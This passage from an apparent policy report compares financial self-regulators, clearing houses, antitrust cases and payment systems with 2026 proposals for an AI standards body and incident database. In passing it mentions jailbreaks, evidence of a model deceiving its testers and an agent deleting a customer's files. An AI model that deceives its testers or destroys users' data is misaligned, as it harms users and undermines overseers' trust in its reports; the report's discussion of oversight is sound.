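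Real directors influence one another, so they are more likely to change sides together than the table assumes. A public director who votes with industry may simply think industry is right. A board could protect itself better by requiring a majority of the public directors as well as a majority of the whole board. Industry would then need four of the six public directors, and if each had a 10% chance of siding with it, it would get them about once in 800 votes. But any three public directors could then block a decision, which would be dangerous for a clearing house in a crisis. An incident database could limit the extra vote to proposals that reduce what it publishes.

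### Nomination, terms and staff

The odds in the table also depend on who picks the public directors. If the industry picks them, and each supports it 20% of the time instead of 5%, its chance of winning a vote on the board of seven and five rises from 4% to 42%.

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposes that an AI body's independent directors be chosen from candidates put forward by a nominating committee with an independent majority. A candidate would need majority support from the industry directors and, separately, from the sitting independent directors. The supervising agency could veto the choice. This is meant to find independent directors whom the industry respects, but the process would also let the industry reject anyone with a record of criticising it. The first independent directors can't be chosen this way because there would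 be no sitting independent directors to vote on them. Thomas suggests that Congress either name them in the law or set up a selection committee that includes civil society.

Staggered terms slow any attempt to take over a board. If 11 directors serve five-year terms and about two leave each year, it takes roughly three years to replace a majority. Thomas wants terms of more than four years and would let only the board remove its members. The US president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas thinks a private board would be more independent than a federal agency. But a director who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever controls the nomination. A single, longer term would remove that reason, though the board would lose good directors sooner.

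A cooling-off period requires a gap between working for the industry and representing the public. EMIR sets it at five years, and FINRA's by-laws set it at one year for people who have worked for a broker. In AI, a five-year gap would exclude nearly everyone who has helped build the current generation of models. Thomas thinks directors need judgment and political skill more than scientific eminence. If that's right, the board can have a long cooling-off period and hire its technical experts as staff. A gap after a director leaves is also useful, because a director who hopes to join a developer next year may already be voting with that in mind.

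Directors rely on staff to tell them about problems. FINRA's own 2009 review found that its staff had been warned repeatedly about Allen Stanford's investment fraud years before it collapsed, and had not followed up properly. Changing who sits on the board doesn't help if a regional office fails to pass on a warning. Thomas proposes full-time staff who report to the board, at a benchmark cost of about $1 million a year per engineer, with separate teams for designing tests and auditing developers. Employees on loan from developers would help draft the technical rules. Each developer would also appoint a safety officer to a joint committee that could report emerging risks directly to the board.

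### The 2026 proposals for an AI standards body

Several AI companies and officials proposed versions of FINRA for AI in 2026, partly in reaction to improvised government action. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal regulation that month, and Google's framework used FINRA's structure.

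On 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a standards body to test the most capable AI models. The body would work under federal oversight and get most of its money from industry. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough.

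The board would include "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". Hassabis doesn't say how many there would be, who would choose them or whether they would outnumber the industry's directors, although FINRA has rules on all three. Choosing technical experts also makes independence harder to secure, because many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked for a company that develops them.

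Three days later, Bloomberg reported a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled hacking would help set safety standards. Including the Wall Street firms, which buy AI and suffer from its misuse, would somewhat limit the developers' influence. The White House was still reviewing the plan and had not settled its funding, its tests or the SEC's exact role.

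The plan for government involvement then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies now planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

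The Standards Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does this in part. Stan found no account of the Authority's enforcement powers.

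According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, the names under discussion for the senior posts included former White House advisers Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, and the investor David Friedberg. The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano's OpenAI post would probably rule him out as a public director under a FINRA-style test, though as an adviser he would have no vote. The body's independence also depends more on who can dismiss its chief executive than on how well known that executive is, and the reports don't specify who would have that power.

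On 29 September, President Trump and AI executives signed a separate voluntary accord on safety. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord set no dates, but in early December its six signatories, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed on some. Each company committed to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and aims to convene an independent committee of its board by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

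These committees resemble the risk function in Principle 2 because they give people outside management a chance to see safety problems. But each would belong to one company and look only at that company. They create no shared board where users or the public could have seats. The Standards Authority might still provide one. In October, *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) described it as still under construction, and it doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

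### The dispute over self-regulation

Supporters of a FINRA for AI argue that the government can't write rules fast enough or pay enough for expertise. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes the argument about speed. A year earlier, the Examiner published an argument for abolishing FINRA. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give a federal agency the same advantages by exempting it from normal pay limits and rulemaking procedures. But Congress has never done this, though it has repeatedly set up supervised private bodies in finance, electricity and horse racing.

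Access to models is another argument for a supervised body. Outside testers now get access to a frontier model only if its developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement that covers a single release. Compulsory membership could require developers to give that access. In a voluntary body led by the developers, a company that expects a bad result can still withhold its model.

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a FINRA-style body could work, but object to giving all of its jobs to one organisation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they propose separating three functions structurally and financially. One organisation would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and would take no money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an existing engineering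 body such as MLCommons. Evaluation would be separate from both.

One concern about FINRA's model is "composition drift", in which public directors' conflicts of interest change and gradually move the board away from public priorities. Counting public seats wouldn't reveal this, since the same directors would still hold them. Splitting the work among three organisations limits the damage, because a developer that gained influence over the testing tools still couldn't redefine a pass. It would also slow the work, as the organisation that writes the specifications would have to learn about new capabilities from people in the other two. That organisation would also need "neutral" funding, but governments and philanthropists have interests too.

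Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, is more sceptical of self-regulation. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026), he argues that the record in finance supports only a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations, with public regulators in the lead. He warns against a system that entrenches a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. The SEC's experience in 2008 supports him. It had supervised the largest investment banks through a voluntary programme, which it closed that September, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had collapsed. Its chairman concluded that voluntary regulation did not work. This is good evidence against the Standards Authority as reported, but weaker evidence against Thomas's version, in which membership is compulsory and an agency can overrule the board.

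In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) also calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. FINRA's definition of a public director doesn't ensure this. It excludes people with ties to the industry but doesn't require anyone on the board to represent the people a bad decision would hurt, so six retired executives from other industries could all qualify.

| Position | Who would write the rules | Government's role |
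|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A standards body whose board includes technical experts and open-source representatives | Federal oversight |
| White House plan, reported by Claims Journal | An independent regulator, with AI and financial firms helping to set standards | The regulator reports to the SEC |
| Standards Authority, reported by The Information | A body set up by three developers | No oversight |
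| Thomas | A body with an independent majority and elected industry directors | An agency approves rules and can veto directors |
| Council on Foreign Relations authors | A specifications body that takes no industry money | The wider system could report to the SEC |
| Steele | Public regulators, with self-regulatory bodies in a narrow role | Leads |

The US Constitution also limits what a private board can do. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents the work of Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier argues that the case for delegation is incomplete, because self-regulation has failed in recurring ways and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may underestimate. He still takes seriously the arguments that the government has too little expertise, moves too slowly and is poorly suited to large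 investments in safety research.

One barrier is the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body's rules can't bind companies unless a government agency approves them. Some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to edit the rules. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against the national horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not modify its rules, and Congress quickly gave the FTC that power. An AI body with binding rules would probably need a supervisor with similar powers, so its board, however independent, would not have final authority over its rules. The Standards Authority might avoid this problem by having no legal force, but then a developer could ignore it.

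Frazier also suggests that other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run by the US government. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry. Both could be right, and whether other countries accept the evaluator may depend on who sits on its board. None of the 2026 plans described here reserves a seat for a foreign government or user, and Thomas would give foreign developers neither votes nor seats.

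Smaller developers have the more immediate worry that the largest labs will write rules that favor themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the rules, "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have particular reason for concern. For instance, a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply with a rule requiring it to monitor every user, but a company that has released its model's weights could not.

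Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board, where they could object to such a rule. Thomas would leave companies that deploy open-weight models out of the self-regulatory body and have the government supervisor write their rules, so that competitors could not write them. As reported, the Standards Authority has neither protection. It would set the benchmarks used to determine which models need testing, and 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round but could come under its standards later. Unless its membership rules change, those developers could have to follow standards that three of their competitors wrote. Thomas would have the supervisor set the threshold because incumbents have an interest in setting it in their own favor.

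## Who may join and on what terms

A small firm needs access to a utility more than a seat on its board, because it may be unable to compete without that access. A bank that can't connect to a payment system has to pay another bank, often a competitor, to send its customers' money. Existing members, who often help write the entry rules, have little reason to object.

### Principle 18 of the PFMI

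According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Principle 18 calls for entry criteria that are "objective, risk-based, and publicly disclosed" and that permit fair and open access. An FMI must justify each limit on access by the safety and efficiency of its own system or the markets it serves, and the limit must fit the FMI's actual risks. If two conditions would control a risk equally well, the FMI should choose the one that excludes fewer firms.

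Some countries have written this into law. In New Zealand, the Financial Markets Authority's *Standard 18 Access and participation requirements* makes these duties binding on operators. The Swiss Confederation's *Financial Market Infrastructure Act* (2015) lets an operator restrict access for safety or efficiency only if no other measure would have the same effect. The operator can also turn away an applicant that would endanger its operations.

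Some derivatives clearing houses used to require members to have $5 billion of capital, which only the largest dealers could meet. A clearing house needs members that can pay their share of a loss, but the risk a member poses depends on its positions as well as its capital. A firm with $100 million of capital and positions that could lose $5 million is safer than one with $5 billion of capital and positions that could lose $6 billion. In 2011 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, barred clearing houses from setting the minimum above $50 million, but they could still require more capital from members that took more risk.

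### Tiered access

Many small firms don't join even when they qualify, because membership takes staff, technology and a contribution to the shared default fund. They rely on tiered access, in which a member connects them to the system. For example, a small broker sends its trades and margin to a clearing member, which passes them on to the clearing house and is liable if the broker fails.

A clearing member has a lot of power over a broker that clears through it. The member sets the fee, can ask for extra collateral, sees the broker's trades and may be able to end the arrangement at short notice. If only three dealers offer the service, and all three compete with the broker for customers, the broker gains little by threatening to leave. Some of the member's demands will be reasonable, since it bears the broker's losses, but an outsider will struggle to tell whether a charge covers that risk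 or penalises the broker for being a competitor.

Principle 18 also covers indirect users, but it applies to the FMI and not to the member that resells access. Under Principle 19, the FMI should manage the risks that tiering creates, but this does not ensure that the broker pays a fair price. The EU partly closed this gap in 2021, when it began requiring members that sell clearing services to offer them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

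### The credit default swap case

Large firms can also keep a competitor out by controlling something it needs. Regulators and investors accused dealer banks of doing this in the market for credit default swaps (CDS), contracts in which the seller promises to pay the buyer if a third party defaults on its debts. Investors traded CDS privately with the dealers. A dealer that bought a contract for $100,000 and sold it for $104,000 earned a spread of $4,000. An exchange, where investors could trade with one another, threatened to shrink that spread.

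Any exchange for credit default swaps (CDS) needed licences from two organisations. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association whose members included the dealers, claimed rights over the "final price" used to settle contracts after a default. Markit, a data company, owned the main CDS indices. In 2008 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the investment firm Citadel planned an electronic platform called CMDX. Investors later alleged that the dealers had conspired to stop ISDA and Markit from granting CMDX the licences, according to Steptoe's *Judge Cote allows credit default swap antitrust action to proceed*.

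The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013) announced a preliminary conclusion that investment banks had colluded to keep exchanges out between 2006 and 2009. The Commission sent its objections to 13 banks, ISDA and Markit. In December 2015 it dropped the case against the banks because the evidence was "not sufficiently conclusive", as Agence Europe's *Thirteen banks removed from CDS investigation* reports. It had already abandoned a case against nine banks over derivatives clearing for lack of proof, according to Reuters' *EU regulators drop case against 13 banks*. ISDA maintained that it had acted properly. The law firm Constantine Cannon describes a related concern that other clearing houses had found it difficult to enter the market.

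The American case also ended without a finding that anyone had broken the law. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved a settlement of *In re Credit Default Swaps Antitrust Litigation* (2016) in which 12 banks and Markit paid $1,864,650,000. In 2014 the judge had dismissed the claims under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolies, but let the conspiracy claims continue. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would be illegal if true. The U.S. Department of Justice had reportedly closed its own investigation in 2013.

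To divide the money, the investors' lawyers assumed that competition would have narrowed spreads by 20%, a figure they based on other markets. In the example above, the investors on the two sides of the dealer each bear half of the $4,000 spread, so each was overcharged by an estimated $400. The settlement came to about $27 per $1 million of the roughly $69 trillion in contracts it covered, before legal fees.

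Neither the payment nor the failure to find enough evidence settles whether the banks conspired. A defendant that loses a US antitrust trial can owe triple damages, so it may settle to avoid that risk. It is much clearer that the dealers had the opportunity to conspire, because any new exchange needed licences from two organisations they were in a position to influence.

In July 2016, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust*, the Commission accepted binding commitments from ISDA and Markit without deciding whether either had broken the law. Both had to keep dealers out of individual licensing decisions and offer licences on fair terms for up to ten years.

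Under Markit's *Commitments Offered to the European Commission*, its advisory committees would have at least 25 members, including the ten largest dealers, at least six investment firms and at least five exchanges, trading platforms or clearing houses. They could advise on technical matters, such as which companies' debts belonged in an index, but couldn't discuss licences or the merits of a new exchange. A lawyer would have to attend every meeting, and Markit would have to record it for an independent trustee to check. Markit could refuse a licence if the product created a serious legal or reputational risk or the applicant lacked experience and resources, but it could not treat a product's novelty as inexperience. Outside arbitrators would settle disputes over terms.

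In the US settlement, ISDA also agreed to create a licensing subcommittee with equal numbers from the dealers and their customers, and to open its meetings to the public.

### FedNow and The Clearing House

Another remedy is to build a public competitor. In November 2017 the large banks' utility, The Clearing House, launched Real-Time Payments (RTP), a system that moves money between bank accounts within seconds at any hour. A year later the Federal Reserve asked for public comment on whether it should build one too. Of the more than 350 commenters who addressed the question, about 320 supported the idea and about 30 opposed it (Federal Reserve, 2019). Most of the opponents were large banks and private operators.

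The Clearing House charged every bank the same price per payment on its RTP network, but small banks feared that it would drop this policy once RTP dominated the market. They had little say over the network's rules, and some worried that competitors would learn about their customers from their payments. In March 2019 The Clearing House added four seats for community banks and credit unions to RTP's business committee. It also committed to flat fees and public rules, but only while RTP remained the country's sole real-time payment network.

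The Fed still saw a risk of "vertical foreclosure", in which a company that controls something its rivals need restricts their access to help its own business. The owners of a young network want as many members as possible, but once it is established they can risk treating their rivals worse. The Fed also doubted that a private operator would find it worthwhile to connect thousands of small banks. By mid-2019, RTP's members made up less than 1% of US banks and credit unions, though they held a much larger share of deposits. A second system would also give banks a backup. The Fed had no general power to regulate payment systems, so it had traditionally influenced them by running its own.

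The large banks replied that RTP was already on course to reach nearly every account by the end of 2020. They argued that a second system would split the market and make banks pay for two connections, and that the Fed's announcement alone had caused some banks to delay joining RTP. Randal Quarles, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, voted against FedNow. Politico (2019) reported that he saw no strong case for the Fed to "crowd out innovation when viable private-sector alternatives are available".

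Critics also objected to the terms of competition. The Fed did not expect to recover its initial investment for at least ten years. It also reserved the right to keep prices permanently below the level a private company would need to charge, which Federal Financial Analytics (2019) warned could give it a significant advantage. The American Bankers Association considered it critical that the two systems could exchange payments, but the Fed did not promise this, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2019).

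FedNow opened in July 2023. Wang and Phan (2026), in *FedNow and the Development of U.S. Fast Payments*, compared the two systems using data from the first half of 2026:

| | FedNow | RTP |
|---|---|---|
| Member banks and credit unions | 1,725 | 1,193 |
| Share of US institutions | 19.7% | 13.6% |
| Payments in the first quarter | 2.73 million | 128 million |
| Value of those payments | $271 billion | $480 billion |

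FedNow's use has grown quickly since then. Banking Dive reports that the number of payments rose 85% in the second quarter and that members include seven of the ten largest US banks.

The two systems share 837 members, so FedNow has 888 that RTP lacks. Some may have joined because FedNow makes it easier to manage their cash. RTP members must put money into a joint account in advance, while FedNow takes payments directly from each bank's account at the Fed. But The Clearing House told Payments Dive that 90% of RTP's participants are smaller banks and credit unions, so many small institutions were willing to join a system that their large competitors own.

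Together the systems have reached about 24% of US institutions. RTP has fallen short of the large banks' forecast, although the prospect of FedNow may have slowed it. Wang and Phan of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond expect competition to restrain prices, but they don't measure whether it has. The best evidence that FedNow acts as a check on RTP is that 70% of RTP's members also belong to FedNow and could send more payments that way if RTP treated them badly.

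A public competitor has its own conflict of interest. The Fed competes with RTP and also holds the joint account RTP needs to operate, so RTP depends on a rival, much as a small broker depends on a clearing member.

### Entry conditions for an AI registry or database

An incident database or evaluation registry doesn't guarantee anyone's debts, so a minimum size for members would do little to protect it. Its main risks are false records, floods of worthless reports, and leaks of restricted details, such as a test's secret questions or a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards).

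Anyone can read the public record without adding to those risks. A person or company that submits a record should have to prove their identity to the operator. Only people who read restricted details need strong security.

| Applicant | Conditions that reduce a risk | Conditions that mostly protect incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Verified staff accounts; security checks before seeing restricted details; a ban on using rivals' reports for commercial purposes | A vote on rivals' applications; early sight of their reports; discounts for volume |
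| Small open-weight developer | The same checks; a digital fingerprint of the model file, to show which version each result describes | Minimum revenue or computing power; sponsorship by a member; a duty to monitor every user |
| Independent researcher | Proof of identity; access to restricted details for one project at a time; a fixed delay before publishing a working attack | Consent from the developer under study; a large flat fee; a ban on publishing poor results |
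| Foreign laboratory | Proof of its legal identity and a named person responsible; the same security checks; limits on details that its government could force it to hand over | A ban based only on nationality; a requirement to join through a domestic partner |

Some conditions reduce risk but also exclude smaller participants. Suppose the operator requires everyone who downloads restricted details to pass a $200,000 security audit. A large developer can easily afford that, but a researcher can't. The operator could control the risk of a leak without the audit by letting researchers study the material on its own secure computers, without downloading it. Under Principle 18, it should offer that option.

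Sponsorship would recreate tiered access. A researcher who could see restricted details only through Developer A would have to consider whether criticising A's model might end the sponsorship.

Foreign laboratories are the hardest case. If a Chinese developer reports that its agent deleted a customer's files, developers everywhere can learn from the report, and there is little reason to refuse it unless a government has ordered the operator to exclude that company. Giving the same developer a working method of getting models to help design a weapon would be much more dangerous, because its government might obtain the method too. The operator can accept the report and still refuse a request for the method. The American government might also demand restricted details from American members, so the operator should consider whether a member's government could obtain the material, whatever the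 country.

Markit's commitments suggest a way to decide on applications. Developers could comment on the general criteria, but staff with no ties to them would apply the criteria. A rejected applicant would get written reasons and could appeal to an outside arbitrator. Three large developers are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which will need some rule of this kind if their smaller competitors are to trust its decisions.

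A public alternative could also help. If a private registry refused to list a small developer's results, a government body such as CAISI could test the model and publish its own results. A second incident database would be less clearly useful, because it could split the record in two. The operators could avoid this by copying each other's public entries, which is much easier than linking two payment systems.

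### What competitors may share

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basis for the conspiracy claims in the CDS case, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without weighing their effects. They judge most other cooperation, including exchanges of information, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Developer A would take little antitrust risk by telling its rivals about a jailbreak and how it fixed the problem. The information makes their products safer and reveals almost nothing about A's prices or plans. But if A also told them that it would delay its next model until March and then charge more for it, the safety purpose would be a poor defence. A near-miss report can contain both safety and commercial information, since a failure in an unreleased model may reveal what the model can do and when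 it is due. An operator can reduce the risk by removing launch dates, prices and customers' names before competitors see the report.

Agreeing on a joint response is legally riskier than sharing a warning. If one member warns the others about a suspicious customer, each can decide for itself whether to close the account, but an agreement among them all to refuse that customer may be an illegal boycott. An agreement to delay new models would restrict output, even if the purpose was safety. The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis suggests would therefore carry much less legal risk if Congress authorised it.

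American law gives some protection to companies that share information. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission advised that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange such information for cybersecurity purposes. Sharing details of a method for stealing data through a chatbot would probably qualify, but sharing evidence that a model deceives its testers might not. Congress set the act to expire in September 2025 and then renewed it for only months at a time, so it is a weak basis for a permanent body.

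The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies fund, is the main existing channel for such exchanges. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum worked with the members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share. The agreement, signed in March 2025, covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

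The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety methods and information about security flaws, and credits the Forum's legal and technical arrangements with "ensuring antitrust compliance". This is the Forum's own assessment, and a private contract can't give members antitrust immunity. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has itself called for clearer frameworks and protections for responsible sharing.

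In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese efforts to steal their technology. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, welcomed the plan but argued that it needed more explicit government oversight. Stolen models can be a security threat, but the three companies also have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors. They would be safer sharing the technical signs of an attack than agreeing on a list of companies to refuse.

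Smaller developers outside the Forum are not parties to its agreement, so they may not get the same warnings. That could itself become an antitrust problem. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative whose by-laws made it harder for a newspaper to join if it competed with an existing member. The cooperative could still set conditions for membership, but it could no longer hold that competition against an applicant. An AI safety body could meet the same standard by publishing risk-based criteria and applying them to its members' rivals as well.

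## Who pays, and who bears the loss when the system fails

A firm that joins a clearing house agrees to help cover losses from other members' failures, and the default waterfall sets the order in which everyone pays. Members of an incident database or evaluation registry make no such promise, but someone still has to pay for the staff and servers, and any large funder can threaten to withdraw its money.

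### The default of Einar Aas

Einar Aas was a Norwegian trader who cleared his own trades at Nasdaq Clearing, the exchange group's Swedish clearing house. In September 2018 he was betting that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together. Weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy pushed them apart, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018).

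On Monday 10 September the gap between the two prices widened by €5.56 per megawatt-hour. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the margin model allowed for about €4, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). Nasdaq Clearing asked Aas for more margin that day. He didn't pay in full, and it declared him in default at 8.20 the next morning. It then held a closed auction to offset his positions and invited only four of the market's 166 members to bid.

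The loss exceeded Aas's deposit by €114 million. The table shows how the waterfall allocated the loss, using the amounts Nasdaq Clearing and Nasdaq (2018) reported in Swedish kronor (SEK) or euros.

| Order | Source of money | Amount available | Amount used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aas's margin | Not disclosed | All |
| 2 | Aas's contribution to the default fund | Not disclosed | All |
| 3 | The operator's "junior capital" | SEK 70 million (€7 million) | €7 million |
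| 4 | Other members' contributions to the commodity default fund | About €157 million | €107 million |
| 5 | The operator's "senior capital" | SEK 200 million (€19 million) | None |
| 6 | Members' contributions to a fund for all the firm's markets | Not disclosed | None |
| 7 | Further calls on members | Not disclosed | None |

The €157 million is an estimate, based on Nasdaq Clearing telling members to replace €107 million, or about 68.2% of their contributions. BIS puts the fund at €166 million. If the commodity fund held €157 million, a loss of €200 million would have emptied it, used up the senior capital and taken another €17 million from the general fund.

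A member with €1 million in the commodity fund lost about €682,000 and had to replace that amount by the following Monday. Members later got much of their money back. Nasdaq Clearing paid them about €20 million and put their final losses at between SEK 250 million and SEK 350 million (roughly €24 million to €33 million), according to Finansinspektionen's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), a decision by Sweden's financial regulator. The rest of the money they recovered presumably came from Aas. Under the waterfall's rules, the operator could recover its junior capital only after members had recovered everything they had put in.

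Aas had deposited too little for several reasons. BIS reports that Nasdaq Clearing halved the margin on his combined position because it assumed German and Nordic prices would keep moving in parallel. The clearing house also charged him nothing extra for holding a large part of a shrinking market, although such a position is expensive to sell quickly.

Finansinspektionen also found the membership rules too weak. Every member in a category needed the same minimum capital, however large its positions, and the firm checked that capital only once a year, from annual reports. Aas was the only private individual among the members, and the published rules only implied that an individual could join.

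Letting only four members bid in the auction may have meant selling at a deep discount, according to *The aftershocks of Einar Aas*, from the trade publication Risk.net. Nasdaq Clearing then held the offsetting contracts until June 2019, which the regulator judged far too long.

The regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300 million, and an appeal court cut this to SEK 250 million, according to *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*. Part of the fine was for a separate error in calculating margin, which Finansinspektionen (2021) said it had not linked to the 2018 losses. Even the reduced fine was more than three times what Nasdaq Clearing lost in the waterfall.

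### Why members want strict rules for one another

If Aas had deposited another €114 million, nobody else would have lost anything. Members who share losses therefore want the clearing house to demand plenty of margin from the others and to turn away applicants who might not pay. Each would also like to post less margin itself, but under a common rule it must meet the standard it wants for everyone else.

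This incentive is weaker for one member than for all of them together. The 166 members lost an average of about €645,000 each. Suppose an investigation costing €2 million would have uncovered the danger in time. It would have saved the members €107 million between them, but any one member that paid for it alone would probably have lost money. Members therefore need the operator to investigate for all of them, and they need enough information to judge how well it does so. Nasdaq Clearing's members had little of that information. Even after the default, the firm told them that Aas's portfolio accounted for less than 5% of the initial margin in its commodity business, but not how large his positions were.

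### The operator's skin in the game

The operator has more information than its members, but it may gain from being lenient. Suppose that lowering a trader's margin would bring the operator an extra €300,000 a year in fees but add a 2% annual chance of a €50 million loss beyond the trader's collateral. The expected loss is €1 million a year, which is more than the extra fees. But if the operator has only €7 million at risk, its own expected loss is €140,000 a year, leaving it with an expected gain of €160,000. The members bear the other €860,000 of the expected loss. The operator would have a financial reason to refuse only if it had more than €15 million at risk.

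This is the argument for skin in the game. *Model Risk at Central Counterparties*, by Wenqian Huang and Előd Takáts, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, looks for evidence of it in quarterly disclosures from 39 clearing groups with 120 product lines, from the third quarter of 2015 to the end of 2018. The clearing houses' own stake averaged about $40 million, compared with an average default fund of $1.3 billion.

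International standards require clearing houses to aim for margin that covers at least 99% of price moves. When a member's loss exceeds its margin, the clearing house records a breach. Huang and Takáts measured the number of breaches, the share of trades without one, how far that share exceeded the clearing house's own target, and the average and largest breach sizes. Their regressions controlled for fixed differences between product lines and for conditions that changed each quarter.

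Larger stakes went with more accurate margins on all five measures, but the statistical evidence is fairly weak, since only two of the results are significant at the 5% level and the other three at 10%. The clearing houses' other capital, which a default doesn't put at risk, had no consistent relationship with margin accuracy. This supports the idea that the threat of loss makes the difference, because if larger stakes were just a sign of a rich and careful firm, other capital might have predicted better margins too.

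Huang and Takáts caution that they haven't shown cause and effect, because an operator that already trusts its model may be more willing to risk its own money on it. They also didn't weigh the costs. A bigger stake might raise margins, making it more expensive for ordinary companies to protect themselves against price changes. Most breaches are small, so a clearing house could do well on these measures and still be unprepared for another default like Aas's.

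Clearing members and operators disagree about how large the operator's stake should be. *Central counterparties need thicker skins* (Albuquerque, Perkins and Rafi) argues for a larger one. Under EU law the stake must equal at least 25% of the clearing house's required capital. For Nasdaq Clearing that minimum was SEK 129 million. It set aside SEK 145 million and assigned SEK 70 million of it to commodities. The SEK 70 million was about 4.5% of the members' commodity fund, close to the 4.1% that Saguato reported for CME. The EU has since added a second layer of operator capital, which the operator uses after the default fund runs out and before it asks members for more.

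Operators reply that their stake is meant to motivate them, and that the default fund is meant to absorb large losses. If the operator covered much more, members would have less to lose and might take bigger risks, a possibility Huang and Takáts also raise. Writing as risk committee chair of the European clearing houses' association, Cerezetti (2020) warned in *The risk of unintended incentives for CCPs and their models* that poorly designed controls on risk models can weaken the incentive to improve those models.

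Both sides have a point. In the example above, a €15 million stake was enough to deter the operator from leniency that risked a €50 million loss. The threshold depended on the extra fees and the chance of a loss, not on the size of the default fund. Critics often express the stake as a percentage of that fund, which shows who bears the loss but gives little indication of whether the operator has enough at risk to be careful. Nasdaq Clearing seems to have concluded that €7 million was too little. It added SEK 200 million of junior capital for 90 days after the default, then set the amount at SEK 200 million until further notice (Nasdaq Clearing, 2018).

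### What a developer loses when a database is wrong

An AI incident database creates none of this pressure. If Developer B hides a near miss, Developer A pays nothing. A loses the chance to learn from the failure, but it may never find out what it missed. It may even benefit when few incidents are recorded, because customers will worry less about AI in general. An evaluation registry gives rivals somewhat more reason to object, since a false high score for B could reduce A's sales. But if everyone's scores are inflated, no developer gains much by saying so.

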